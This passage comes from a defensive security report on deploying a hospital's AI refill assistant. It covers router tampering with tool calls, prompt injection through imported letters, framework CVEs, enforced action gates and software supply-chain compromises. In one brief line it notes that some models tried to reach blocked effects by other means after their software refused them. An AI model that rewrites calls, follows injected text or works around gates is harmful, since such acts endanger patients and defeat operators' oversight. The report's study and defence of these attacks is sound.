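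Extra defences blocked 31% to 64% of the malicious calls. A list of permitted domains and packages did worst on average, while a second model that the researchers contacted directly, without the router, did better. Liu and colleagues also tested defences on the client's side, with mixed results. The simplest kind of injection lowered agents' success rates on their original tasks by only 1 to 7 percentage points, so a developer who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed little.

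The exact percentages depend on three tasks and a set of attacks that the researchers wrote themselves. The built-in reviewers failed for a more general reason, which also applies to the patient portal. If the hospital's output filter uses a second model and reaches it through the same router, the router's operator can show the filter one text and the patient another. The filter should therefore reach that model by a different route.

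The hospital should also find out which routers its developers use. A developer can add one by changing a single web address in an agent's settings, as Crosley points out, so the IT department may not know about it.

### What the LiteLLM flaws of 2026 let attackers do

A hospital that runs its own router no longer has to trust an outside operator, but it becomes responsible for the router's faults. The open-source router LiteLLM has a long public record of faults, but this doesn't show that it is worse than closed products, whose faults are harder for outsiders to examine.

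Attackers needed no account to exploit CVE-2026-42208, the most urgent router flaw of 2026. When LiteLLM checked a caller's key, it placed the caller's text directly in a database query, so an attacker could change the query. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53476*, this could expose the database and the credentials the router manages. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, reported that attackers began using the flaw within days of its publication in April.

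An attacker needed a LiteLLM key to exploit CVE-2026-42271, but even the least privileged kind was enough. LiteLLM let users preview an MCP server before saving it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the preview request could contain a command, which LiteLLM then ran on its own machine with its own privileges. An employee with a key for a small experiment could have taken over the computer that held every provider key. The maintainers published their advisory on April 25, according to GCVE's copy, *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026). On June 8, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

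CVE-2026-84377 let any user make LiteLLM send a request to a different address with the organisation's own provider key included. OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) explains that LiteLLM checked requests for forbidden settings but missed some and did not look inside every nested field. The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) listed no known exploitation as of December 1 and advised upgrading "when convenient". A hospital should upgrade sooner, because a general severity score can't account for how many departments share a router or what their provider accounts allow.

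LiteLLM had made a similar mistake before. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* traces it to a 2024 flaw whose fix checked only the outermost level of a request and could still be bypassed in version 1.82.0. Zenity Labs ran decoy servers and recorded 2,721 requests from 21 addresses between April and June 2026. Nearly all were attempts to make the router send out its master key. They could succeed only on an older version with no master key or with the example key from the documentation.

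Other permission checks failed too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could change the router's configuration and make it run new code. Any logged-in user could also become an administrator by editing their own account, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2600* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026) describes how someone without an account could use the tools connected to the router. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describes a way into the management pages that worked only under conditions most deployments don't meet.

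| Flaw | Access the attacker needed | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| PYSEC-2026-2597 | Any login | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | None | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any router key | 1.83.7 |
| PYSEC-2026-2600 | Any login | 1.83.10 |
| PYSEC-2026-3479 | None | 1.84.0 |
| PYSEC-2026-388 | None, under specific conditions | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any router key | 1.88.6 for older releases; 1.96.2 for the newest affected ones |

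Crosley checked eleven LiteLLM advisories that a Python security database added on October 1, including CVE-2026-84377, and found that none of them affected releases from 1.97.0 onwards. A team that upgraded only to 1.84.0 would have fixed six of these flaws but left its provider keys open to any user.

### Running a router with fewer ways in

Four of the seven flaws needed only an ordinary login or key, so the risk depends heavily on how many people hold one. The patient assistant should have its own router, and its application server should hold the only key for sending requests to it. Staff experiments and coding agents can share a second router with separate provider accounts. Someone with access to a trainee's test project then can't use a flaw of this kind to reach the patients' messages.

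The hospital should also switch off or block functions it doesn't use. CVE-2026-42271 and PYSEC-2026-3479 both involved LiteLLM's support for MCP. The hospital's router doesn't need that support, because the orchestration code calls the refill plugin directly. The management pages should be on an internal network and protected by a long random master key.

A firewall should let the router connect only to the addresses of approved providers. This would have stopped CVE-2026-84377 from sending a key to an attacker's server, even on an unpatched version. It doesn't stop every theft, so someone also has to check what the router sends back to its callers. *InferD* (2026), a study that used decoy AI servers, captured requests that carried a credential-collecting program to a fake LiteLLM server. The program was meant to return the credentials inside the server's ordinary reply, so monitoring only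 for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it.

The router should fail over only to a short list of models that have each passed the end-to-end test, and should return an error when none is available. It should log which model was requested and which one the provider named in its reply. The hospital should store that log on a different machine so that an intruder on the router can't erase it.

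Attackers exploited CVE-2026-42208 within days, so a monthly update schedule is too slow. Somebody has to read the advisories every working day and have the authority to install an urgent fix or take the router offline. Installing updates quickly also carries a risk, since attackers published poisoned LiteLLM releases in March 2026. If the hospital ran a vulnerable version while people it doesn't fully trust could reach the router, it should replace every provider key and other secret stored there, then search the logs for connections to unfamiliar addresses.

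### Choosing between the four routes

No major provider signs its tool calls, and few routers run inside enclaves, so for now the hospital's security depends heavily on who operates the routers that carry its model traffic.

| Route | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the provider | No router can read or rewrite messages; fewer components to test | Separate keys and bills for each provider; the hospital builds its own failover |
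| Contracted cloud service | An identifiable company with a contract and security staff; several models under one account | The company can read and change messages, and may change how it routes them |
| Self-hosted router | No outside operator; the hospital controls logs and fallback models | The hospital has to fix flaws within days; one break-in exposes every key |
| Reseller | Low prices; access where providers don't sell directly | An unknown chain of suppliers and little recourse if something goes wrong |

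A single high-stakes assistant should connect directly to the model provider by default. Crosley also recommends direct access where possible, and otherwise wants customers to have an outside reason to trust the router's operator, such as a contract or a jurisdiction where they can enforce one.

Liu and colleagues count cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI Service as routers but did not test them. A cloud service makes most sense when the same company already stores the hospital's records, because sending it the patients' questions then adds little exposure. The company should disclose its own suppliers and commit in the contract to using a fixed model version and giving notice before changing it.

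A self-hosted router suits a large organisation with several applications, several providers and staff who can respond to a security advisory the same day. A smaller hospital without such staff would probably be safer buying a managed service than running LiteLLM itself. The router should connect to the hospital's own provider accounts, because with a reseller behind it, an unknown operator would again be handling the traffic.

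Resellers are acceptable for experiments with public or invented data, but they are a poor choice for patient records or for tool calls that change anything, whatever the discount. If no provider sells in the hospital's country, the hospital can use an open-weight model on its own servers instead of a reseller, though it then has to run the model and check its chat template itself.

The hospital in the example has one assistant and one model provider, so it could connect its application server directly to that provider and remove the router and the unknown reseller from its inventory. It would lose automatic failover, and during an outage the portal would have to show patients the pharmacy's telephone number instead.

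## Hardening orchestration code and limiting what it can do

Connecting directly to the provider removes the router, but the orchestration code still executes every tool call. The model's judgement is weak protection. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models access to a command line, and 17 installed malware when given direct malicious instructions.

### Where text turns into action

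The orchestration code calls the model, executes its tool calls, and usually saves the conversation so the patient can continue later. An ordinary programming mistake in any of these steps can give a piece of text privileges it should never have.

The model's reply deserves as little trust as text a stranger types into a web form. If the code pastes the reply into a database query or runs it as a program, anyone who can influence the reply controls the query or the program. Microsoft (2026) found such a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its own framework for building agents. A single prompt started the calculator on the computer that ran the agent. Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless demonstration, but an attacker could run a harmful program the same way. The agent had only chosen a tool and passed parameters into code, as its developers intended.

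Saved conversations carry a similar risk. A program saves an object by converting it into text and loads it by rebuilding it from that text. If the loading code rebuilds whatever the text describes, a passage that an outsider planted in the conversation can be loaded as a trusted part of the program.

Shared credentials make other mistakes worse. Application servers often log in to the record system with one account that can open every chart. The record system then has no way to check which patient the server is acting for, so a tool call with the wrong patient number opens the wrong chart.

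Many agents ask for a person's approval before they execute a tool call, but users can turn this off. Users had done so in most of the coding sessions that reached the decoy relays run by Liu and colleagues.

### Severe flaws in LangChain, Langflow and n8n

LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models, marks its own saved objects with a reserved key. Until December 2025, it didn't neutralise that key when it appeared in outside data, so LangChain could load the data from storage as one of its own objects. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) describes the consequences of this flaw, CVE-2025-68664. Under the old default settings, such an object could load secrets from the server's environment, where developers commonly keep providers' API keys. The most common route for an attack was through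 fields of the model's reply, which prompt injection can influence. In the hospital, a sentence hidden in an imported letter could start such an attack.

Applications that loaded only data they had saved themselves were also vulnerable, because some of that data originally came from outside. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package fix the fault and tighten the defaults, so LangChain now loads only listed types of object and no longer fetches secrets automatically. A developer can undo each of these restrictions with one setting, so an engineer should search the hospital's code for those settings after upgrading.

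Langflow lets people assemble AI workflows by connecting boxes in a browser. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could submit code for it to check, without logging in. Recorded Future's *Langflow* explains that the checking function compiled and executed the code without adequate safeguards. Python runs some parts of a function's definition as soon as it loads them, so the check could execute an attacker's commands. On May 5, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed this flaw, CVE-2025-3248, as exploited, according to MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code*. Decoy servers were still recording attempts to exploit it in late October 2026, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* shows.

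A hospital that upgraded only to 1.3.0 would still be vulnerable. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another flaw that let strangers run code. On October 28, 2026, IBM, which makes Langflow, published four more flaws. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists two with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 that require no account and affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One involved automatic login, which was on by default. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that anyone who requested an automatic login received a session with full administrator rights. Earlier fixes had shortened the session but hadn't stopped Langflow from issuing it. A third flaw let a user with few rights get Langflow's built-in assistant to write a component containing operating system commands and submit it. IBM gave no workaround, so operators had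 to install version 1.13.0.

The flaw in n8n, a platform for automating work across applications, let an attacker without a login read files on the server through certain web forms, according to GitHub's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026). Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) adds that the attacker could in some cases go on to run code, and that the server needed a custom form that accepted uploads without checking the type of content. A form where patients upload letters from other hospitals might have met that condition.

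The n8n developers released the fix for CVE-2026-21858 on November 18, 2025, and the advisory followed 50 days later. A researcher published working attack code that same day. Hospitals that installed routine updates already had the fix by then, but those that waited for a security warning had no time to install it before the attack code was public.

Neither the 2025 Langflow flaw nor the n8n flaw involved the model, so even thorough testing with malicious prompts would have missed them. The hospital also needs a conventional security test of the web application around the model. It should keep workflow builders off the public internet and require a login even on the internal network. Microsoft (2026) explains one reason for the login in its account of AutoGen Studio, another tool for building agents. If an agent reads untrusted web pages and can also reach privileged services on its own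 machine, a hostile page may be able to reach those services through the agent. Microsoft fixed the fault in AutoGen Studio before it entered a release on Python's public package registry.

### Rules that injected text can't change

A rule in the system prompt works only if the model follows it, but people can easily mistake it for a technical barrier. *False Floors* (2026) reports testing four safety settings, including user confirmation and a ban on network access, on the same 130 attack episodes. No attack succeeded with these settings, compared with 170 of 360 in matched runs without them. Yet none of the 520 runs with the settings showed any sign that software had blocked an action, such as a permission error or a refused connection. In 86 of those runs, the agent's output or the grader's explanation mentioned the policy.

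The agents probably read the policy and declined, although the data can't rule out other explanations. If they did, all four settings depended on the same judgement, and an attack that persuaded the agent would get past all of them. A tester can check for this by sending a forbidden tool call directly to the gate, with no model involved, and seeing whether it returns an error, as it should.

An enforced rule runs in a separate program between the orchestration code and the tool, so injected text that changes a tool call's arguments can't change the program that inspects them. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, point out that defences built around the model don't cover other callers, such as scripts. A permission layer can apply the same limits to the model and to these other callers.

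The rule should judge a call by its effect, because the tool's name reveals too little. The defence in *LivePI* (2026) can treat a shell command that inspects local files differently from one that reads secrets or sends data elsewhere. Cerbos' *Policy-driven MCP routing*, from a company that sells authorisation software, similarly argues that whether a record is safe to open depends on which record it is and whom the agent is acting for. Han saw some models try to achieve the same effect by other means after the agent's software had blocked them. Several refusals in a row should therefore end the session and alert someone.

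Some harmful actions consist of steps that each look acceptable. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker that translates each action into logical constraints and uses a solver to compare them with fixed rules. In one scenario, agents tried to split a forbidden bank transfer into smaller ones. In another, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to move data out of the company. No attack succeeded in either scenario, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The guarantee assumes that no action can bypass the checker and that the constraints accurately describe what the action will do. A hospital can manage without a solver, but its limits should count earlier actions, because ten correct refills in one week are as dangerous as one refill with ten times the tablets.

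### Narrow credentials and sandboxes

The shared account is worth replacing early because doing so limits the damage from flaws nobody has found yet. When the patient logs in, the hospital's login service can issue a token that only permits reading her active prescriptions and creating a refill draft for her. The token can expire after perhaps 15 minutes, so someone who steals it gets access to one patient's prescriptions for a few minutes. The pharmacy system has to check the token itself, since a compromised application server could falsely report that the token had passed.

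The refill assistant does not need to run shell commands or code written by a model, so engineers should remove those functions from its server. A bank's assistant for analysing spreadsheets may need to run such code. It should run the code in a sandbox that contains only the files for that task, holds no credentials and is deleted afterwards.

Like the router, a sandbox should be able to connect only to listed destinations. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends in particular blocking connections to the machine itself, the internal network and the cloud provider's metadata service, from which programs on a cloud machine can often obtain credentials. These restrictions do little against attacks that stay inside the application, such as a tampered database query or a request for another patient's record, so narrow credentials and action rules have to deal with those.

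### The defences that Liu and colleagues tested

Most evidence on gates comes from coding agents, whose tool calls are often shell commands. Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. They used 1,000 harmless commands, 500 commands with an attacker's address substituted, and 500 installation commands with the name of a malicious package substituted. Crosley gives the results:

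| Defence | Substituted address | Substituted package | Attack behind a trigger | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate that fails closed | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Log that nobody can edit | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The gate blocked any command that downloaded from an unlisted domain or installed an unlisted package. Its false alarms all came from legitimate mirror sites missing from the domain list. Both lists are needed, because a gate that checks only domains would allow the malicious package, which comes from the usual registry.

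Liu and colleagues then tested the gate against an attacker who knew about it. This attacker either hosted the malicious file on a permitted domain or placed a script on the machine for a harmless-looking command to run later. The gate stopped none of these attacks. All the samples came from the researchers' own scripts, so neither the perfect score nor the complete failure predicts how the gate would perform in a real deployment. The gate is still worth having against careless attackers.

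Anomaly screening scores each command on features such as risky shell patterns. Its false alarms would be a serious burden. If a hospital's developers ran 10,000 agent commands a day and one was malicious, screening would flag about 670 harmless commands, while the gate would stop about 100. Screening would have an 89% chance of flagging the malicious command if it were a plain injection. When limited to 1% false alarms, screening caught only 43.5% of the substituted addresses and almost none of the substituted packages.

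The log helps investigators find out which sessions an attack reached, but it does not prevent attacks. Xie and colleagues note that none of the three defences can protect secrets already sent in a request.

A gate can also stop working without anyone noticing. Claude Code can run a checking program, called a hook, before each tool call. Crosley found in Claude Code's documentation that if a hook crashes or takes too long, it doesn't block the call, and that a mistyped file path silently disables the check. An engineer should test for this by stopping the checking program and confirming that the next tool call fails.

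### Rules for a warfarin refill

Coding agents need thousands of different commands, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to find a harmful one that the gate permits. The hospital assistant needs a single action, so its rules can be much stricter. The pharmacy system should enforce them, because every other component on the path could be the compromised one:

1. The patient in the draft is the patient in the login token.
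2. The drug, strength, directions and quantity match an active prescription in her record.
3. Enough time has passed since her last supply.
4. Before anyone dispenses the drug, the clinician who approves refills, here a pharmacist, has signed this exact draft.

If the pharmacy system can't complete a check, for example because the record is unavailable, it refuses the refill. The comparison in the second rule has to be exact. Checking against a dose range would suit a new prescription, but here it would probably miss the router's change from 2.5 mg to 5 mg, since both are ordinary strengths of warfarin tablet. The pharmacist signs the whole draft with a key that the application server doesn't hold, so any later change to the draft invalidates the signature.

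| Compromised component | What it attempts | What the pharmacy system does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Hidden instructions make the model request a different drug | Refuses, because she has no prescription for it |
| Router | Changes 2.5 mg to 5 mg | Refuses, because the strength doesn't match |
| Retrieved letter | Makes the model use another patient's number | Refuses, because the token belongs to her |
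| Refill plugin | Sends the same correct draft ten times | Accepts one and refuses the rest as too early |
| Application server | Marks a draft as approved | Refuses to dispense, because there is no valid signature |
| Any of these | Tells her that ibuprofen is safe | Nothing, because no action reaches it |

None of these refusals requires the hospital to know which component was at fault or how the attack worked. The rules would work just as well if the model made a mistake without any attack. They don't protect against an attacker who controls the pharmacy system, the login service or the pharmacist's computer. An attacker on the application server could also use the tokens of logged-in patients to request refills they don't want, though only at the prescribed dose and subject to the pharmacist's approval.

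### Harm done only in words

The last row of the table is the most serious gap. If the patient believes the answer and takes ibuprofen from her own cupboard, she may bleed without any tool call. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) documents the same gap in a system that controlled an agent's tools. A model answered a dangerous request with written instructions instead of a tool call, so the gate had nothing to inspect. A second model, added to screen the text, caught all four dangerous answers in a fixed set and passed all three harmless ones, but the set is far too small to establish a detection rate.

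A general safety filter may not help much here, because "ibuprofen is fine for back pain" is correct for most people. The hospital's filter needs the patient's drug list, taken directly from the record. For a few well-known dangers, a fixed rule can go further. If her record contains warfarin and her message mentions ibuprofen, the portal displays a warning written by a pharmacist, regardless of the model's answer. Rules like this cover only the combinations someone thought of, so the end-to-end tests remain the main check on advice.

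Action rules also miss required actions that never happen. A compromised component could discard the refill request and tell the patient that her tablets are on the way. She might then run out of a drug that protects her from blood clots. The portal should therefore show the refill's status directly from the pharmacy system, separately from the assistant's answer.

### When approval becomes a routine click

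A pharmacist who approves 200 correct drafts a day will find it hard to read the next one carefully. This objection to human approval is largely right, and the coding sessions with approval switched off suggest that many people would rather not be asked at all. Approval therefore shouldn't be the only safeguard against a manipulated draft reaching the patient. With the four rules in place, a carelessly approved refill still gives the patient a drug they already have a prescription for, in the prescribed dose and at roughly the right time.

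The pharmacist can then concentrate on questions that the rules can't answer, such as whether the patient should still be taking warfarin at all. The approval screen should show what has changed since the last refill, including new drugs, her latest clotting test and her original message. Her mention of ibuprofen might prompt the pharmacist to call her, which would catch the bad advice that the action rules missed.

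The hospital should require approval only where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when dispensing a prescription, and not for looking one up or creating a draft. The same principle helps with coding agents. If harmless commands run freely inside a sandbox, developers see a prompt only when an agent tries to install something or connect to an outside system, so they have less reason to turn prompts off. Administrators should also lock the prompt setting so that developers can't change it.

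The hospital can test whether its pharmacists still read the drafts by occasionally adding a faulty one for an invented patient, with dispensing disabled. The draft should contain a fault that the rules don't catch, such as prescribing a drug that, according to a note in the chart, the patient's doctor stopped last week. Pharmacists should know that such tests take place, but not when. Small tests prove little, because a team that catches all 20 planted faults could still be missing up to about 14% of such faults. Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. If the team misses several, giving each pharmacist fewer drafts will probably help more than another reminder to be careful.

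## Protecting the update path: lessons from supply-chain incidents

The pharmacy system's rules limit what a compromised component can do, but the hospital also wants to avoid installing one. Harmful code often arrives in a routine update to a package that engineers already trust. In 2026, attackers twice targeted users of LiteLLM, the open-source router, in this way. A hospital that connects directly to its model provider may still have LiteLLM on its servers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) notes that agent frameworks, MCP servers and orchestration tools can install it as a dependency.

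### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's publishing token

The March attack began in Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source program for scanning software for known flaws. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack to late February, when someone exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole an access token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on March 1 and started replacing its credentials, but not all at once. It later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.

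On March 19, a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to tamper with Trivy's release tags, the readable names (such as version numbers) that point to particular commits. Many projects run Trivy automatically through a small GitHub component. The group redirected 76 of that component's 77 tags to code that stole credentials. The real scan still ran afterwards and produced normal output.

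LiteLLM ran the security scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes each release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three contributing faults. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived secrets for publishing releases. One of these secrets was the token for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python packages. Trivy could read this token even though it did not need it.

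### Two poisoned releases in 13 minutes

The attackers uploaded their releases directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on March 24, and version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52. Both searched the machine they ran on for more than 50 kinds of secret, including server login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and API keys for model providers. They sent what they found to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's name. They also tried to install a backdoor that contacted the attackers' server every 50 minutes for new code to run.

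A bug in the malware exposed the attack. LiteLLM version 1.82.8 ran the malware whenever Python started, and the malware itself started Python. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that each copy therefore launched another until the machine ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing a Cursor plugin that had brought in LiteLLM as a dependency. According to the timeline from FutureSearch (2026), he had to force his laptop to restart 11 minutes after the installation, when about 11,000 processes were running. He investigated and reported the release to PyPI. Trend Micro believes that without the bug the malware could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

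Published accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is the better one to use because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than LiteLLM's estimate.

PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads of "a compromised version", so it may have counted only one of them. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because an automated build can download the same package many times a day.

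The accounts also differ on when the malware ran. According to PyPI's report, it ran on installation, but according to PyPI's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), it ran when a program imported LiteLLM. The advisory is closer for 1.82.7, whose malicious code was in the proxy server module and ran when a program loaded that module. For 1.82.8, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the GitHub report that the code ran every time Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. A server that had installed 1.82.8 but never used LiteLLM was therefore still exposed.

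LiteLLM's official Docker image (a package containing the program and everything it needs) was not affected by the compromise because its build pinned its dependencies to specific versions. Many other users had not pinned theirs. The compromised releases were downloaded 119,000 times in two and a half hours, a period in which LiteLLM normally has about 225,000 to 300,000 installations (15 to 20 million a week). From these figures, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

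### When the official build is the one that's poisoned

In March, a careful user could have noticed that version 1.82.8 had no matching release on GitHub. SolarWinds customers had no such clue in 2020. Intruders had installed a program on the company's build server, and while the server was compiling Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. The source code in the repository still looked clean, and SolarWinds signed the compiled software with a valid signature before shipping it to as many as 18,000 customers. Nobody discovered the backdoor for more than eight months, until the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

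In 2024, an attacker using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression library found in most Linux systems. The attacker had contributed to the project for about two years and become one of its maintainers, then used that access to publish a release with the backdoor hidden in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later because logins on his machine had become half a second slower.

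LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, resembled SolarWinds. After March, the company had separated the steps of its pipeline and replaced its permanent PyPI token with short-lived ones. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describes how an attacker got around these improvements:

1. On May 27, a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly and removed the file, but never revoked that key.
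2. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave control of every repository without another login check.
3. The attacker used this control to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. On October 21, the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

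LiteLLM releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier in the week of the attack so it could publish fixes faster. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably made the attack harder to notice but didn't make it possible.

Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the official pipeline built and signed the malicious version of LiteLLM. PyPI offered it for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and Docker tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to it for almost an hour longer. Users could have detected the problem by comparing the package with the tagged source code, which lacks three of the package's files according to OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), but not by checking the signature. Scanning is less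 dependable than this comparison. According to the same record, the scanning service Amazon Inspector found nothing malicious in 1.107.0, though it may have examined a copy without the extra files.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

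### Access tokens held by a hosted chat assistant

Customers of Drift, an AI chat assistant for company websites, lost data in August 2025 without installing anything harmful. Drift runs on the servers of its owner, Salesloft. To let it look up and record contacts, customers had given it access tokens for their accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Salesloft's investigation found that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

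Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used Drift's tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export records from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare reported that the attackers took the text of its customer support cases. It found 104 of its own API tokens in that text and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

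A hospital can't pin or delay software that a supplier hosts, but it can limit the access tokens it gives the supplier. Like the refill assistant's token, an appointment chatbot's token should be short-lived and narrow, allowing it only to see free slots. If the record system supports it, the token should also work only from the supplier's network addresses. The hospital's inventory should list every outside company that holds such a token, and the hospital must be able to revoke each token without waiting for the supplier. Staff also need a safer way to share passwords than typing them into support tickets, because anyone who steals the tickets gets the passwords too.

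### A clean source and a tampered copy

Cursor's extension marketplace gets extensions from Open VSX, a public registry, and serves them from a cache of copies kept for fast download. On October 29, 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in that cache, but the malware was never on Open VSX. A hospital that had reviewed the extension on Open VSX would have approved a clean file, while its developers would have received the altered one from Cursor.

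Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks, a supplier of model training and hosting. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed, which gave the attacker access to some of Cursor's internal tools and eventually to the cache. As with Trivy and Drift, secrets left in one system gave access to the next.

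The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, to at most 5,000 users. According to Cursor's *Security notice — malicious version of Anthropic.claude-code (2.1.313)*, the extension sent out details of the user's machine and tried to set up remote access. Mistakes in its code and missing administrator rights stopped the remote access from working on most machines. The notice named only version 2.1.313, but Cursor's update two weeks later also named 2.1.312. Someone at the hospital therefore has to keep reading a supplier's notices even after the first search finds no affected version.

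The hospital can avoid this kind of substitution by treating extensions and packages the way it treats approved plugins. Developers' machines should install only the hospital's own reviewed copies, and only after checking their hashes. Plugin4Shell showed that several coding agents lack this check.

### Locked dependencies and isolated secrets

A lock file lists every package a program needs, including indirect ones, with an exact version and a hash. The installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce a proper lock file because it records versions without hashes. If the hospital had used a lock file made before March 24, its builds would have kept installing the old LiteLLM throughout the attack.

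The same rule applies to anything an outsider can rename or repoint. The hospital should identify container images by hash instead of by a name like "latest". It should also pin build pipeline tools to a commit hash, since a project that had pinned Trivy's component to a version tag would almost certainly have run the malicious code. Not using a package at all is safer still. In May 2026, attackers poisoned more than 170 npm packages and the Python client of the model company Mistral. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's API directly instead of using the client.

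The hospital's own build pipeline packages the wrapper and installs it on the application server. Tests and scanners should run in an environment without secrets. That environment can pass the finished package and its hash to a separate release step that holds the installation credential and runs no outside tools. The credential should expire within minutes so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

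LiteLLM's October compromise shows that short-lived credentials don't stop someone who controls the pipeline that requests them. The application server should also require an approval that the pipeline's administrators can't give or switch off, such as a signature from a hardware key that a second engineer carries. This requirement has to stay in force during busy weeks, when people most want to relax it.

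### How long to wait before updating

A lock file protects the hospital until someone updates it. PyPI recommends a waiting period, during which installers ignore recently published versions, and uses three days as its example. A hospital might choose seven. The value of waiting depends on how quickly other people find the problem:

| Incident | Time until withdrawal or discovery | Would a seven-day wait have helped? |
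|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| telnyx, a Python package attacked in the same campaign | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | Yes |
| Claude Code extension at Cursor | About 11 hours | Only if the wait applied to the file itself as well as the version number |
| xz Utils | About five weeks | No |
| SolarWinds | More than eight months | No |
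| Salesloft Drift | Not applicable | No, because customers installed no update |

Waiting works against attackers who are easily noticed or whose targets include people who look closely at new packages, but it does nothing against patient attackers. If everyone waited a week to install new versions, malware could still be found during that week, because companies and volunteers scan new packages without using them in production. PyPI, for example, automatically quarantined telnyx based on reports from trusted researchers. It is reasonable to worry that waiting would delay detection, since McMahon found the March attack because his computer installed the new version within minutes. But a hospital shouldn't volunteer to provide that early warning for everyone else.

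Waiting to install an update leaves any flaw it fixes open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 new releases is poisoned and that attackers have a 5% chance each day of exploiting a known flaw in the hospital's router. Installing the fix at once carries a 1% risk, while waiting seven days carries a risk of 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If an update fixes no security flaw, waiting avoids the 1% risk, and the main drawback is getting a feature late.

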